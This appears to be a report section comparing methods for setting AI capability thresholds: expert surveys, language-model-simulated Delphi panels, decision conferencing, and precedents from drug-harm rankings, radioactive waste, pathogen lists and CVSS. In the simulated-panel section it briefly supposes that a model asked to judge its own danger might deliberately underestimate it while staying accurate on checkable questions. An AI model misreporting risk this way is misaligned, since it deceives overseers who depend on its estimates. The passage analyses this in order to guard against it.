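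The risk figures can't be checked, and the one checkable prediction soon looked wrong. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach that level on the test after 2030, but testing for the same study indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. A threshold set at that level would therefore have been overdue on the day the study was published. This doesn't discredit the 1.5 percent estimate, because people can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still understand epidemics. But it suggests asking biologists what would follow from a given ability and asking others when it will arrive.

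### Surveys of experts' concerns

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the largest panel so far, 272 experts from 37 countries, in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Its question was broader, covering 24 risks that ranged from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

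If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for concentration of power. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates for the first two fell to about 12 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

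A company can't use these percentages to set a threshold. They aren't tied to any level of AI ability, so they would be the same wherever the company drew its line. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad, covering more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to things like democracy and privacy. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths is equivalent to a loss of about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial criterion. Yet $100 billion is only a fifth of what cybercrime may already cost each year. An expert who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of catastrophe could therefore have been thinking of a pandemic or of a moderate rise in online theft.

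Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigation scenario vague and accept that experts will have imagined different policies, so the fall from 21 to 12 percent is not a reliable estimate of how well safeguards work. They also describe the results as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The published ranges, such as 15 to 27.5 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, show how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was.

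People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and answer only about their own specialty, may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for much larger disasters. The survey is more useful for deciding which dangers to study first, though the wording of the question still matters. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their top three concerns.

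In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about thresholds themselves. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 experts invited, from government, business, universities and civil society, responded to 98 statements. Most agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies might underestimate a risk to stay below a threshold. Most also agreed that thresholds should be justified, but there was no consensus on how. The nine justifications in the survey included threat models, cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion and the public's preferences, but not MCDA, so the results don't show whether experts would accept it.

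These answers could help a company choose who takes part and what to publish. They contain no estimate of harm, and a statement that most experts support may still be a poor guide to where to set a threshold. The questions may also have encouraged support for thresholds in general, since none of them covered whether thresholds were a good idea.

### Panels simulated by language models

Human panels are slow, so SaferAI replaced them with an AI model for its other eight types of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and an intelligence officer. Lorenz and Fritz extended this to a full Delphi process, in which one AI model plays the experts and also summarises their answers between rounds. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

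The simulated panels were tested on questions with known answers. They had to predict one AI system's hidden score on a cybersecurity test from the other systems' scores. Across three tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean. When the names of the systems and the test were removed, the correlation between predicted and true scores on Cybench fell from .97 to −.22.

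The second result shows that the panels use evidence, but most of their improvement came from learning which AI systems were involved. A typical rationale placed a model between one known to be weaker and one known to be stronger. Knowing how AI models rank helps somewhat in predicting a test score, but very little in predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. On one of the tests, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than all those the panel had seen, which is the situation a company faces with each new frontier model.

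Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 and had not resolved their disagreement. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels were near the human medians for probabilities but not for numbers of attackers and attempts. For the hardest task, the human medians were 30 groups and 400 attempts, compared with 27 and 310 from GPT-5.1 and 175 and 900 from Opus 4.1. In the simplified calculation above, these estimates imply yearly damage of $614 million, $429 million and $8.1 billion, respectively. With a limit of $500 million on added damage, GPT-5.1's estimates would lead to no threshold, while Opus 4.1's would put the hardest task at about 16 times the limit.

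SaferAI found a similar pattern with its simulated experts. Their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower, and the total risk could be more than ten times lower. In two of the nine scenarios, their estimates implied that current AI reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their ranges, which were narrower than the baseline and so left some of the worst outcomes out of the average.

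Different personas running on the same model don't give independent expert judgments. In the repeat of the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary of the group's answers. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore use another developer's model, and shouldn't treat agreement among personas as a sign of certainty.

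The discussion round can also spread a mistake. One question in the ransomware study was about the ransom when a victim pays. The briefing gave both the typical ransom, $550,000, and the share of victims who pay, 30 percent. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas wrongly multiplied the two and started from $165,000. The only Opus persona to start from the right figure then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and every persona then started from about $550,000. Organisers of a human panel could rarely rerun a question, because they would have to bring everyone back.

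Another difficulty arises when the risk comes from AI itself, because a company could be using its own model to judge whether that model needs costly safeguards. Training may have given the model too favourable a view of its maker's products, and a model with its own goals might deliberately underestimate the danger. The tests on hidden scores wouldn't necessarily catch this, since a model could be accurate on questions with known answers and misleading on the rest. Existing results show no consistent bias of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the human experts, but Claude Opus 4.1 often gave higher ones. However, those questions were about criminals, and a model has a more direct stake in questions about whether it would escape human control.

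A more immediate concern is that a company could rerun a simulated panel, at $11 a run, with different models and wordings until the estimate suited it. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the questions and models in advance, using models from several developers, and publishing every run. Simulated panels would then be a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before a human panel meets, and to see whether new evidence is likely to change the human panel's answers. The estimates that affect a threshold most, such as how many people would attempt an attack, should still come from human experts.

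## Does decision conferencing make judgements more stable?

The two groups in SaferAI's malware pilot answered the same question about the hardest task, and their final answers differed by more than 30 percentage points. In a decision conference, a facilitator helps experts and decision-makers work through such disagreements by building one MCDA model together. Participants usually rate these meetings above ordinary ones and tend to leave in closer agreement. But there is very little evidence on whether the same people would reach the same result again, or whether another group would reach it too.

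### How a conference works

Cameron Peterson, who worked for a consulting firm in Washington, ran the first decision conference in the 1970s, largely by accident. He expected the head of Westinghouse's elevator division and a few colleagues, but about 20 managers arrived, so he spent three days building a model with all of them. Lawrence Phillips of the London School of Economics (LSE) developed the method further. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025) describes how he runs decision conferences after more than 50 years of such work.

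The person accountable for the decision attends the conference with the "key players", who have relevant knowledge or responsibility for part of the problem. Beforehand, the accountable person sends everyone a "calling note" that explains the meeting's purpose and expected stages and asks them to consider what information they could contribute. Conferences last one to three days and have no fixed agenda or prepared presentations, according to LSE.

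The group begins with the decision-maker's concerns and its own aims. It then chooses the options and criteria, supplies the scores and weights, explores the results and agrees on what to do next. In practice, people go back and forth between these stages. The facilitator can show results from a half-finished model, so participants soon see how their scores and weights affect the results. In *Decision conferencing*, Phillips calls the model a "tool for thinking" and warns against treating its output as the right answer.

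The facilitator keeps time, asks for evidence, checks that people mean the same thing by words such as "risk", and brings the group back when it drifts to a safer subject. Phillips insists that the facilitator must never tell the group what to decide. At one conference, the leaders of several drug-development teams were arguing angrily over a shared budget. Phillips asked them to stop and discuss how well they were doing at the task. "Not very well," someone said. After 10 or 15 minutes discussing why, they went back to the budget and worked constructively.

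Phillips aims for what he calls a requisite model, one just good enough to settle the problem. The group can stop when further work on the model produces no new insights. In an early case, a company's board had refused for 11 months to redesign a product that had nearly killed a user. Board members disputed several of the probabilities and financial figures in Phillips's model, so he changed them on the spot. The old design came out ahead only if he made three of the changes together, and nobody on the board believed all three. The board approved the new design without agreeing on the numbers.

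A group setting a capability threshold could reach agreement the same way. In the worked example, everyone who gives harm avoided a weight below .647 favours the middle threshold, provided they agree on the other inputs. The group can adopt that threshold without agreeing on a single weight, and record the objection of anyone who gives harm avoided a higher weight.

### Satisfaction, agreement and commitment

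*The Effectiveness of a Facilitated Group Decision Support System (Decision Conferencing)* (Chun, 1992) gives the most detailed figures. Chun sent questionnaires to 245 participants in 22 British and American conferences. The 142 who replied compared their conference with a similar ordinary meeting on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference. The table shows the average scores on six of the twelve questions, overall and for three of the facilitators.

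| Aspect of the meeting | All | Peterson | Phillips | Hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | 5.96 | 6.18 | 5.92 | 5.67 |
| Flexible, creative process | 5.70 | 5.93 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Chance for everyone to contribute | 5.37 | 5.72 | 5.28 | 4.75 |
| Acceptance by others affected | 5.16 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Clear accountability for actions | 4.88 | 5.44 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| Actions carried out | 4.66 | 5.00 | 4.51 | 4.25 |

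Conferences averaged above 4 on all twelve questions. Their lowest scores were for accountability and for carrying out what the group had agreed, both important for a safety threshold. Chun's explanation is that when a manager seeks agreement with colleagues and subordinates in a meeting, the manager's personal responsibility can blur. An AI company could reduce this problem by naming the final decision-maker before the conference starts.

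These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Participants made the comparison from memory, and 42 percent of those contacted didn't reply. Peterson chose his more successful conferences for the study, whereas Chun selected the others at random. Phillips also helped shape the research, and the computer company ICL, which hosted five of the conferences, helped pay for it.

McCartt and Rohrbaugh (1995), in *Managerial Openness to Change and the Introduction of GDSS*, surveyed participants in 26 conferences hosted by the State University of New York. People reported the most benefit when their organisation was flexible, the group was smaller and they believed they had made important decisions. The survey compared conferences with one another, so it can help organisers plan one but can't show that conferences work better than ordinary meetings. Their 1989 study drew on 114 responses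 from 14 conferences.

Measuring agreement is more informative than asking people whether they agree. In *How Effective Are Decision Analyses?*, Schilling, Oeser and Schaub (2007) recorded participants' preferences before and after decision analysis in six cases, and asked them to compare the process with their organisation's existing one. Schilling's (2007) thesis, *The contribution of socio-technical decision analysis to strategy development processes*, reports that the analysis helped to align the groups' preferences and that participants rated it above the existing process on eight measures. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from that of discussion, because it didn't include similar groups that talked without a model. Schilling also found weaknesses in how the groups exchanged information, and proposed adding outside experts.

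Commitment means that people will act on the result, even if they don't agree with it. *Transparent prioritisation, budgeting and resource allocation with multi-criteria decision analysis* (Phillips and Bana e Costa, 2007) recommends conferences to managers who must divide a budget and need many people to support the outcome. But *A study of the perception of the impact of modeling* (Wood, 2004) found that this support can be weaker than it looks. Wood interviewed 12 participants from each of two conferences at which British local councils allocated money. In one, most participants were not committed to the outcome, although the firm that ran the conference had reported that they were. In the other, all 12 expressed some commitment, often with reservations.

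One of Wood's participants said in a questionnaire that he was highly committed, but gave the outcome only 2 out of 7 when asked whether it was the best available in the circumstances. His interview suggested that he was committed to his job and would have carried out whatever the council decided. Staff at an AI company might likewise enforce a capability threshold they thought was badly placed, and a survey of commitment would not reveal their doubts.

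### Accuracy

A group can be satisfied with a decision, agree on it and commit to it, and still be wrong. *Analysis Placebo*, a 2009 article on risk management, argues that many risk assessment methods seem useful to the people who apply them but don't work. It endorses a proposal by Robert Clemen, the critic of Cooke's performance weights, to call a method strongly effective only if it measurably improves results, for example by reducing industrial accidents. None of the conference studies above applied such a test. It would be very hard to apply to capability thresholds, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to tell within a few years whether one procedure prevents more of them than another.

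Wood cites a review that counted more than 200 controlled experiments on related tools for group decisions by mid-1998, over 90 percent of them with students. *Conflict Management in a Computer-Supported Meeting Environment* describes one in which some groups used meeting software, some followed the same procedures by hand, and some had no support. This design can separate the effect of the computer from that of the procedure. Groups with the software differed from the others in how much conflict they had and how they handled it, but the software's effects varied from group to group.

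*Effects of Technological Support on Decision Making Performance of Distributed Groups* (1997) reports an experiment in which group decision software improved consensus and accuracy in groups that met by video, although the overall results were mixed. This is some evidence that a structured procedure can help people answer questions of fact. It is less relevant to swing weights, because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

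### Small changes in the inputs

Decision conferences have the clearest advantage when testing how far the result depends on particular numbers, because people who disagree can try their own figures and see whether the result changes. Phillips describes a company that was deciding whether to build a factory. It had already paid consultants to interview its staff, build a model elsewhere and return with a recommendation, but felt that the consultants had missed the real problem. At the conference, the group made the weights depend on how the market for the company's main product developed. When participants varied their assumptions about the market, they came to prefer refurbishing an existing factory, which the company soon did.

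The sensitivity analysis doesn't require a conference, since an analyst working alone could vary the same inputs and get the same results. Participants add knowledge of which changes are plausible, but they can all overlook the same one. In the malware pilot, the more worried group might never have thought to test a figure as low as the other group's.

The board dismissed the three combined changes because no member believed all three, but that does not make the combination unlikely. If each change had a 30 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 2.7 percent if they were independent, but could be as high as 30 percent if they had a common cause. For a capability threshold, a single new way of getting past safeguards could raise the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage together, so the facilitator should ask what could make several estimates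 wrong at once.

### Repeating the exercise

None of these studies had a group rebuild its model from scratch months later. The nearest evidence comes from individuals. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, repeatedly asked stakeholders in a Swiss wastewater decision to weight the criteria, using swing weighting and a version that combines it with SMART. The weights changed over time with both methods, though less with plain swing weighting. The ranking of the options was steadier, with one decentralised system coming first or second in about nine out of ten elicitations. A company should therefore check whether both its weights and its preferred threshold stay the same.

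Surveys of what people would pay for public goods have found similar instability. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* notes that studies that question people twice generally find significant differences in their preferences. Some of these changes may be reasonable. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026), which examines choices about COVID-19 vaccines in nine countries, argues that researchers should consider whether outside events would have changed the answers. A serious cyberattack between two conferences on AI thresholds could give participants good reason to put more weight on preventing harm.

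A conference might improve repeatability by making people define what they are weighting. Phillips worked with radiologists who were comparing chemicals that improve MRI scans. They agreed on the scores but not on the weights, because the right weights depended on the patient's age and condition. They then described eight types of patient and agreed on a set of weights for each. A panel on biological weapons could have the same difficulty if some members were picturing a lone novice and others a well-funded laboratory. Without a clear description, even one person might picture the novice in March and the laboratory in September, and give different weights as a result.

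To measure this effect, researchers would have to give the same group the same briefing some months later and ask them to weight the criteria again. The original numbers would have to be hidden, since people who remember choosing .50 may choose it again. Researchers would also need a comparison group whose members weighted the criteria individually, without a conference, both times. If the conference group's weights changed less, that would be good evidence that the conference had made their judgements more repeatable.

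### Different panels and the effect of seniority

These studies also never gave the same problem to two independent conferences. The malware pilot comes closest. On the hardest task, members of each group agreed closely with one another, but the groups disagreed with each other. The pilot was tiny and was not a decision conference, but it shows why agreement within a panel is poor evidence that another panel would agree.

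If people agree because they follow a senior colleague, the result can become less stable. Suppose the weights that specialists would give harm avoided follow a bell curve with an average of .55 and a standard deviation of .12, and a company picks eight of them at random. If they answer independently, there is about a 1 percent chance that their average will exceed .647, which would lead the panel to select the early threshold. Now suppose one member speaks first and the other seven each move halfway towards that person's weight. This halves the spread among the seven, so the panel looks more united. But the chance that it selects the early threshold rises to about 8 percent, because the average depends heavily on who spoke first. The panel's average is about as stable as that of three people who answer independently.

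Different facilitators could also lead similar groups to different results. Chun found that five facilitators differed considerably on which parts of a decision matter most. Dividing 100 points among four stages, Peterson gave 5 to evaluating the options and 50 to implementing the decision, while another facilitator gave evaluation 45 and implementation 20. Two groups with identical expertise might therefore spend very different amounts of time on their scores and weights.

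### Pressure from the group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to match the lengths of lines after several others, who were secretly working with him, had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers privately. Weights may be easier to influence because, unlike line lengths, they have no visible right answer. But a decision conference gives people reasons and time to question them, which Asch's participants didn't have.

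Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In group polarisation, people who already lean towards caution or towards risk lean further that way after talking to one another. This happens partly because they compare themselves with the rest of the group, and partly because they hear more arguments for the side most of them already favour. Wood includes it in a long list of problems with group decisions. Phillips expects discussion to shift people's attitudes to risk and thinks this helps them agree on a way forward. But such shifts could leave a panel of mostly safety researchers and a panel of mostly product managers further apart than their members were at the start.

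Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) examines this kind of problem. It could be serious for a capability threshold if only one person has watched novices attempt a laboratory procedure. A facilitator can ask each expert for evidence the others may not have, but the weak exchange of information in Schilling's cases suggests that building a model together doesn't guarantee that experts will share what they know.

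Participants in Chun's survey thought they had more opportunity to contribute than at ordinary meetings, which is somewhat reassuring about dominant voices. However, the most senior executives rated conferences more highly than other managers did. Chun attributes this to the abstract problems that senior people face, which a model makes easier to see. Senior people might also give higher ratings if conferences tended to produce the result they wanted, and we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

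Business pressure may also narrow the discussion. In an earlier study of 12 conferences at one organisation, all with the same facilitator, Chun found that groups worried about falling profits or competition considered fewer options and criteria. An AI company that expected a rival to release a model soon might do the same, which is a reason to hold the conference well before its own release.

Facilitators can influence the outcome without recommending anything. Wood found that participants who were unsure about the process relied more heavily on the facilitator. Phillips admits, for example, that he mistakenly asked the radiologists to weight the criteria for a typical patient, an idea from his work on approving new drugs. The experts had to point out that it didn't suit their decisions. In Chun's survey, participants rated Phillips's conferences clearly higher on some aspects than those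 run by Peter Hall of ICL. The difference almost disappeared among marketing and sales managers, so it probably had a lot to do with who attended. Nobody measured whether the choice of facilitator changed what the groups decided.

The choice of participants can undermine even a conference that goes well. One of Wood's councils reached an outcome that met the group's objectives, but excluding other people caused so much difficulty that participants thought they were unlikely to use the method again. At the other council, officials prepared the options, and the elected councillors joined only on the second day, to evaluate them. If an AI company's safety board joined that late, it could weight the criteria but would have no say in which thresholds were considered.

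### Conference or anonymous Delphi rounds?

Rowe and Wright's review gives a company some reason to prefer Delphi to ordinary discussion for the factual estimates behind a threshold. It doesn't establish which method is better for weights, where the choice depends on which problems the company most wants to avoid.

Delphi's anonymity protects better against the influence of seniority and fear of criticism, but it doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the majority. Someone who learns that their weight is unusually high may lower it to fit in, as one of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts abandoned a correct estimate because it was an outlier. Convergence over several rounds is therefore no better evidence of stability than agreement in a meeting.

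A conference is better than a Delphi study for working out what people are supposed to be weighting. The radiologists needed to talk before they realised that the question was badly framed. In a Delphi study, participants might have kept sending back weights while each imagined a different patient. Conference participants can also add an option when the existing ones are unsatisfactory, and a conference is much quicker. These advantages are considerable when a group is still deciding what a capability threshold should cover.

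A company can use the meeting to define the options and criteria, then collect weights the way the IDEA protocol collects estimates. Each person would give weights privately and anonymously, once before a discussion and once after it. The analyst would keep both sets and calculate which threshold each person's weights select. If nearly everyone's first weights already select the same threshold, group pressure during that discussion can't explain the agreement. If the agreement appears only in the second set, the company should ask a separate panel to weight the criteria before it calls the threshold stable.

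## What happened when other fields ranked hazards this way?

Drug researchers have come closest to giving separate panels the same problem. Between 2010 and 2019, panels in Britain, the EU and Australia scored roughly the same drugs on the same 16 criteria. Officials have also used MCDA to compare ways of storing nuclear waste and to rank dangerous pathogens, and security engineers rate software flaws with a related formula. Most of these exercises ranked hazards without setting a threshold, so they provide more evidence about scoring than about how to set thresholds.

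### Drug harms

David Nutt, a psychiatrist, chaired the British government's advisory council on drugs until the home secretary dismissed him in 2009, after he publicly disputed the government's policy. In 2010 he, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published a ranking of 20 drugs in *The Lancet*. A committee of specialists that Nutt had founded scored the drugs in a one-day workshop.

Nine of the criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships. The other seven covered harm to other people, such as crime, family breakdown and economic cost. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and a score of 0 meant no harm. The group's swing weights gave harm to users 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%.

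Alcohol came first with 72 points, 46 of them for harm to others, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Based on the published figures, crack would overtake alcohol only if the weight on harm to users rose from 0.46 to about 0.69, so moderate disagreement over that weight wouldn't change which drug came first.

Forty experts from across the EU later scored the same drugs and gave alcohol 72, heroin 55 and crack 50. In 2019, 25 Australian experts gave alcohol 77 and put crystal methamphetamine second with 66. This is good evidence that alcohol's position doesn't depend on one group's opinions, though weaker than three independent studies would provide, because Nutt co-wrote all three papers and the later panels could have known the British results. A Dutch panel that used a shorter list of harms placed tobacco among the four worst drugs, while the British panel had placed it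 sixth.

Panels that closely agree on a ranking can still disagree about which hazards exceed a threshold. If a government banned every drug that scored above 52, crack would be illegal under the British panel's scores but legal under the European panel's, although both panels ranked it third.

*Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011) argued that even perfect harm scores couldn't determine which drugs to ban, because "users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies". Alcohol's high score doesn't show that prohibition would reduce the harm, since prohibition could create a violent black market. The same objection applies to a company that scores AI models and restricts those with the highest totals. The objection is much weaker if the company instead scores candidate thresholds by what would happen if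 it adopted each one.

The Australian researchers also found a mistake in how the British panel counted harm. The panel scored harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly for the country as a whole. Tobacco therefore scored 26 and the sedative GHB 19, although Britain had about 170 times as many smokers as GHB users. When the researchers adjusted their own scores for the number of users, cigarettes rose to second place. A panel scoring AI capabilities could repeat the mistake by scoring one criterion on how much a model helps each attacker and another on total deaths.

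A cut-off can also allow a drug that people can easily turn into a banned one. On the British scores, any cut-off between 27 and 54 would allow powder cocaine but ban crack, which is made from it. Similarly, two AI models could each fall below a threshold but together give an attacker the ability that the threshold was meant to control.

Caulkins and colleagues thought the weighted sum was wrong because dependence and harm interact. They compared a substance that causes only dependence to water, and a deadly one that nobody wants to arsenic. A substance that is both harmful and hard to give up is far worse than the sum suggests. They proposed a "harm matrix" with no total, in which each drug has one row for its harms under current law and another for its likely harms under a different law. A company could similarly give an AI model one row with safeguards and another without. But officials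 would still have to weigh the columns against one another, and without stated weights nobody could check how they had done it.

In his reply, Nutt argued that governments already reduce each drug's harms to a single legal class, so an imperfect model could be "good enough to be useful" (Medical Xpress, 2011). Another critique, *The concept of drug harms*, points out that ecstasy scored no more than 9, although people had considered it extremely harmful two decades earlier. That change may reflect better evidence, but it also shows how much judgements of harm can change over time.

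The ranking had little effect on British law. Khat, a mild stimulant, also scored about 9, and the government banned it in 2014 against its advisory council's advice. Stevens and Measham, who observed policymaking from inside the civil service and the council, describe a ratchet in which scientific research can lead to tougher drug laws but not to more lenient ones. Decision-makers who aren't bound by an analysis may accept only the results that suit them.

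### Nicotine products

In 2013 Nutt and Phillips worked with about ten other experts to compare 12 nicotine products on 14 criteria similar to those used for drugs. Their 2014 paper gave cigarettes a total score of 100, small cigars 64, pipes 21 and e-cigarettes about 4.

Public Health England, then a government agency, announced in 2015 that e-cigarettes were around 95 percent less harmful than smoking. The nicotine paper was one of the main sources for this figure, which soon appeared in health campaigns and political debate. But the paper had acknowledged a "lack of hard evidence" about most products on most criteria, and said the organisers had no formal rule for choosing the experts.

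The percentage was also easy to misunderstand. Unlike the scores in the worked example, the nicotine panel's scores had a true zero, meaning no harm, so it made sense to say that one product scored a twentieth of another. But the total combined illness and death with harms such as family hardship and environmental damage, using weights the panel had chosen. A smoker who heard "95 percent less harmful" would probably have taken it as an estimate of the risk to their own health.

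An editorial in *The Lancet* called the evidence for the figure extremely weak and pointed to the panel's interests. One member was chief scientific adviser to an organisation that had helped fund the work, and had also consulted for an e-cigarette distributor. These ties don't prove that the scores were biased, but readers couldn't rule out bias by checking the data, because there was little data for most of the scores.

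Defenders of the estimate pointed out that vapour contains far less of most of the chemicals that make smoking deadly. In 2018 the US National Academies found conclusive evidence that smokers who switch completely to e-cigarettes reduce their exposure to many toxic substances. The estimate may therefore have been roughly right about health, although the panel's procedure couldn't establish that. In 2020 Thomas Eissenberg and colleagues argued that the estimate was out of date because e-cigarettes had become more powerful since the panel met. An estimate of what AI models can do for an attacker would go out of date much sooner.

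### Radioactive waste

British plans for storing nuclear waste stalled in 1997, when the government refused permission for an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site. In 2003 it set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which had members from varied backgrounds and reviewed the options from the beginning. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an earlier advisory body had recommended that any new process include public involvement, openness and outside review of the scientific evidence.

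The committee started with a long list that included firing the waste into space, and narrowed this to several forms of storage and burial. Specialists scored the remaining options against 11 main criteria, including security, cost, the burden on future generations, and public safety before and after 300 years. Committee members then weighted the criteria, after hearing from the public and from groups with a stake in the decision. The committee also compared the options by discussion, without adding up scores.

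Burial deep underground did better than long-term storage across a wide range of weights. In 2006 the committee recommended burial, along with secure storage in the meantime and a search for communities willing to host a site. The government accepted the main recommendations that October.

Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), in *Nuclear risk management on stage*, describe the recommendations as "remarkably well-received". They had worked on the committee's MCDA, so they were judging a process they had helped to run. But two scientists left the committee in 2005, one of them dismissed by ministers, and both complained that it was neglecting scientific expertise.

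In *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, Dietz and Morton (2011) considered the committee's work fit for purpose but thought it should have expressed uncertainty as explicit probabilities. They compared it with the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change economics that did. A single score for long-term safety can hide a small chance of a serious leak. This would matter even more for an AI threshold, since a small chance of disaster is the main reason to have one.

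The committee's success was also limited, because agreement that burial was the best type of solution didn't produce agreement on a site. Cumbria's county council withdrew from the search for one in 2013, and Britain still has no deep repository. A company could likewise persuade people that a threshold should depend on how much a model helps novices, and still face a dispute over how much help is too much.

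### Dangerous pathogens

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of diseases that could cause emergencies and lack vaccines or treatments. *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Mehand et al., 2018) explains how WHO chose them. A Delphi study first reduced a large number of candidates to a short list. Experts then used MCDA to rank the short list on criteria such as how easily a disease spreads between people, how severe it is and whether medical countermeasures exist. After a final Delphi round, they chose ten diseases in January 2017. Mehand and colleagues tested the result with a sensitivity analysis.

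This procedure lets experts correct a ranking that looks wrong, but it also lets them restore the answer they expected. Comparing the ranking before and after the last round would show how much they changed it.

In 2018 the WHO added "Disease X" to its list, to stand for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified as a threat. The pathogen that caused COVID-19 was unknown at the time, although the list already included its close relative SARS. Scoring known hazards can't rank one that nobody has thought of, so the WHO reserved a place for it. A frontier safety policy could do the same by requiring a review whenever a model shows a dangerous ability that no threshold covers.

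Other public health bodies have used similar methods. For *Communicable Diseases Prioritized for Surveillance and Epidemiological Research* (2011), German researchers scored 127 pathogens on ten criteria and asked 86 experts, most of whom had no part in the scoring, to set the weights. *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective* (2024) used MCDA, which a French committee chose after reviewing the alternatives. In these cases a pathogen's rank affects research and monitoring, and narrowly missing the top group has no drastic consequences.

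Laboratories that hold a pathogen or toxin on the US select-agent list must register with the government, let it vet their staff and meet security rules. Possessing one without registering can be a crime. Officials review the list every two years with the help of expert rankings.

Segaran Pillai and colleagues (2022) tested whether MCDA could support these reviews. They scored more than 70 pathogens on 15 criteria and asked specialists in each pathogen to check the scores. They then plotted each pathogen by how difficult an attack would be and how serious its consequences would be, rather than adding all the scores into one total, and looked for a region of the chart that contained the agents worth regulating. The result largely matched the existing list, as did a separate analysis that used a series of yes-or-no questions to rule out pathogens of low concern.

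Keeping the two totals apart prevents a mild but easily used pathogen from looking the same as a deadly one that is hard to use. But some pathogens fell close to any boundary the researchers tried, so small changes in scores or weights could decide whether a laboratory faced the security rules. The match with the current list supports the method if the list is sound, but if past officials made mistakes, the method may have reproduced them. AI companies would face the same uncertainty if they judged a formal method by whether it returned their existing thresholds.

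### Software vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an industry forum of security teams, maintains it. Under version 3.1, an analyst answers questions about how an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage the attack would do. One question is whether the attack works over the internet. A formula turns the answers into a score, which falls into one of five bands from "None" to "Critical".

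To build that formula, a group of experts judged the severity of real vulnerabilities, and analysts adjusted the formula until its scores fitted those judgements. For version 4, released in 2023, the developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared examples from the groups so that the developers could order the groups from least to most severe. The experts then decided where in that order each band should begin, which is close to what an AI company would have to do when setting a threshold on a scale of model abilities.

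The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws with a formula. This makes scoring fast and lets thousands of organisations use the same scale, but near a boundary, a small difference between two flaws can change the severity rating. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a system scores 9.8, which is Critical. If the victim has to click on something first, it scores 8.8, which is High.

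Many organisations attach consequences to the scores. Under payment card rules, businesses have had to fix internet-facing flaws that score 4 or more before they can pass a security scan. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency gave federal departments 15 days to fix Critical flaws and 30 days for High ones. Two years later, it also required them to fix any flaw on a list of those attackers were known to be using, whatever its score.

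That change reflects the most common criticism of CVSS, that severity isn't the same as risk. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci found in 2014 that choosing which flaws to fix by high CVSS scores alone was about as effective at stopping the attacks that occurred as choosing at random. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have also criticised the formula for treating ordered categories as measured quantities and for lacking a published justification.

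People don't apply the scale consistently either. Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 196 users to rate several common types of vulnerability, and later asked 59 of them to rate the same ones again. About 68 percent of those 59 changed at least some of their severity ratings. These were experienced users answering fairly specific questions about known flaws. A panel judging whether an AI model gives "substantial help" to a novice would be answering a vaguer question, and would probably be less consistent unless the company defined the phrase with examples.

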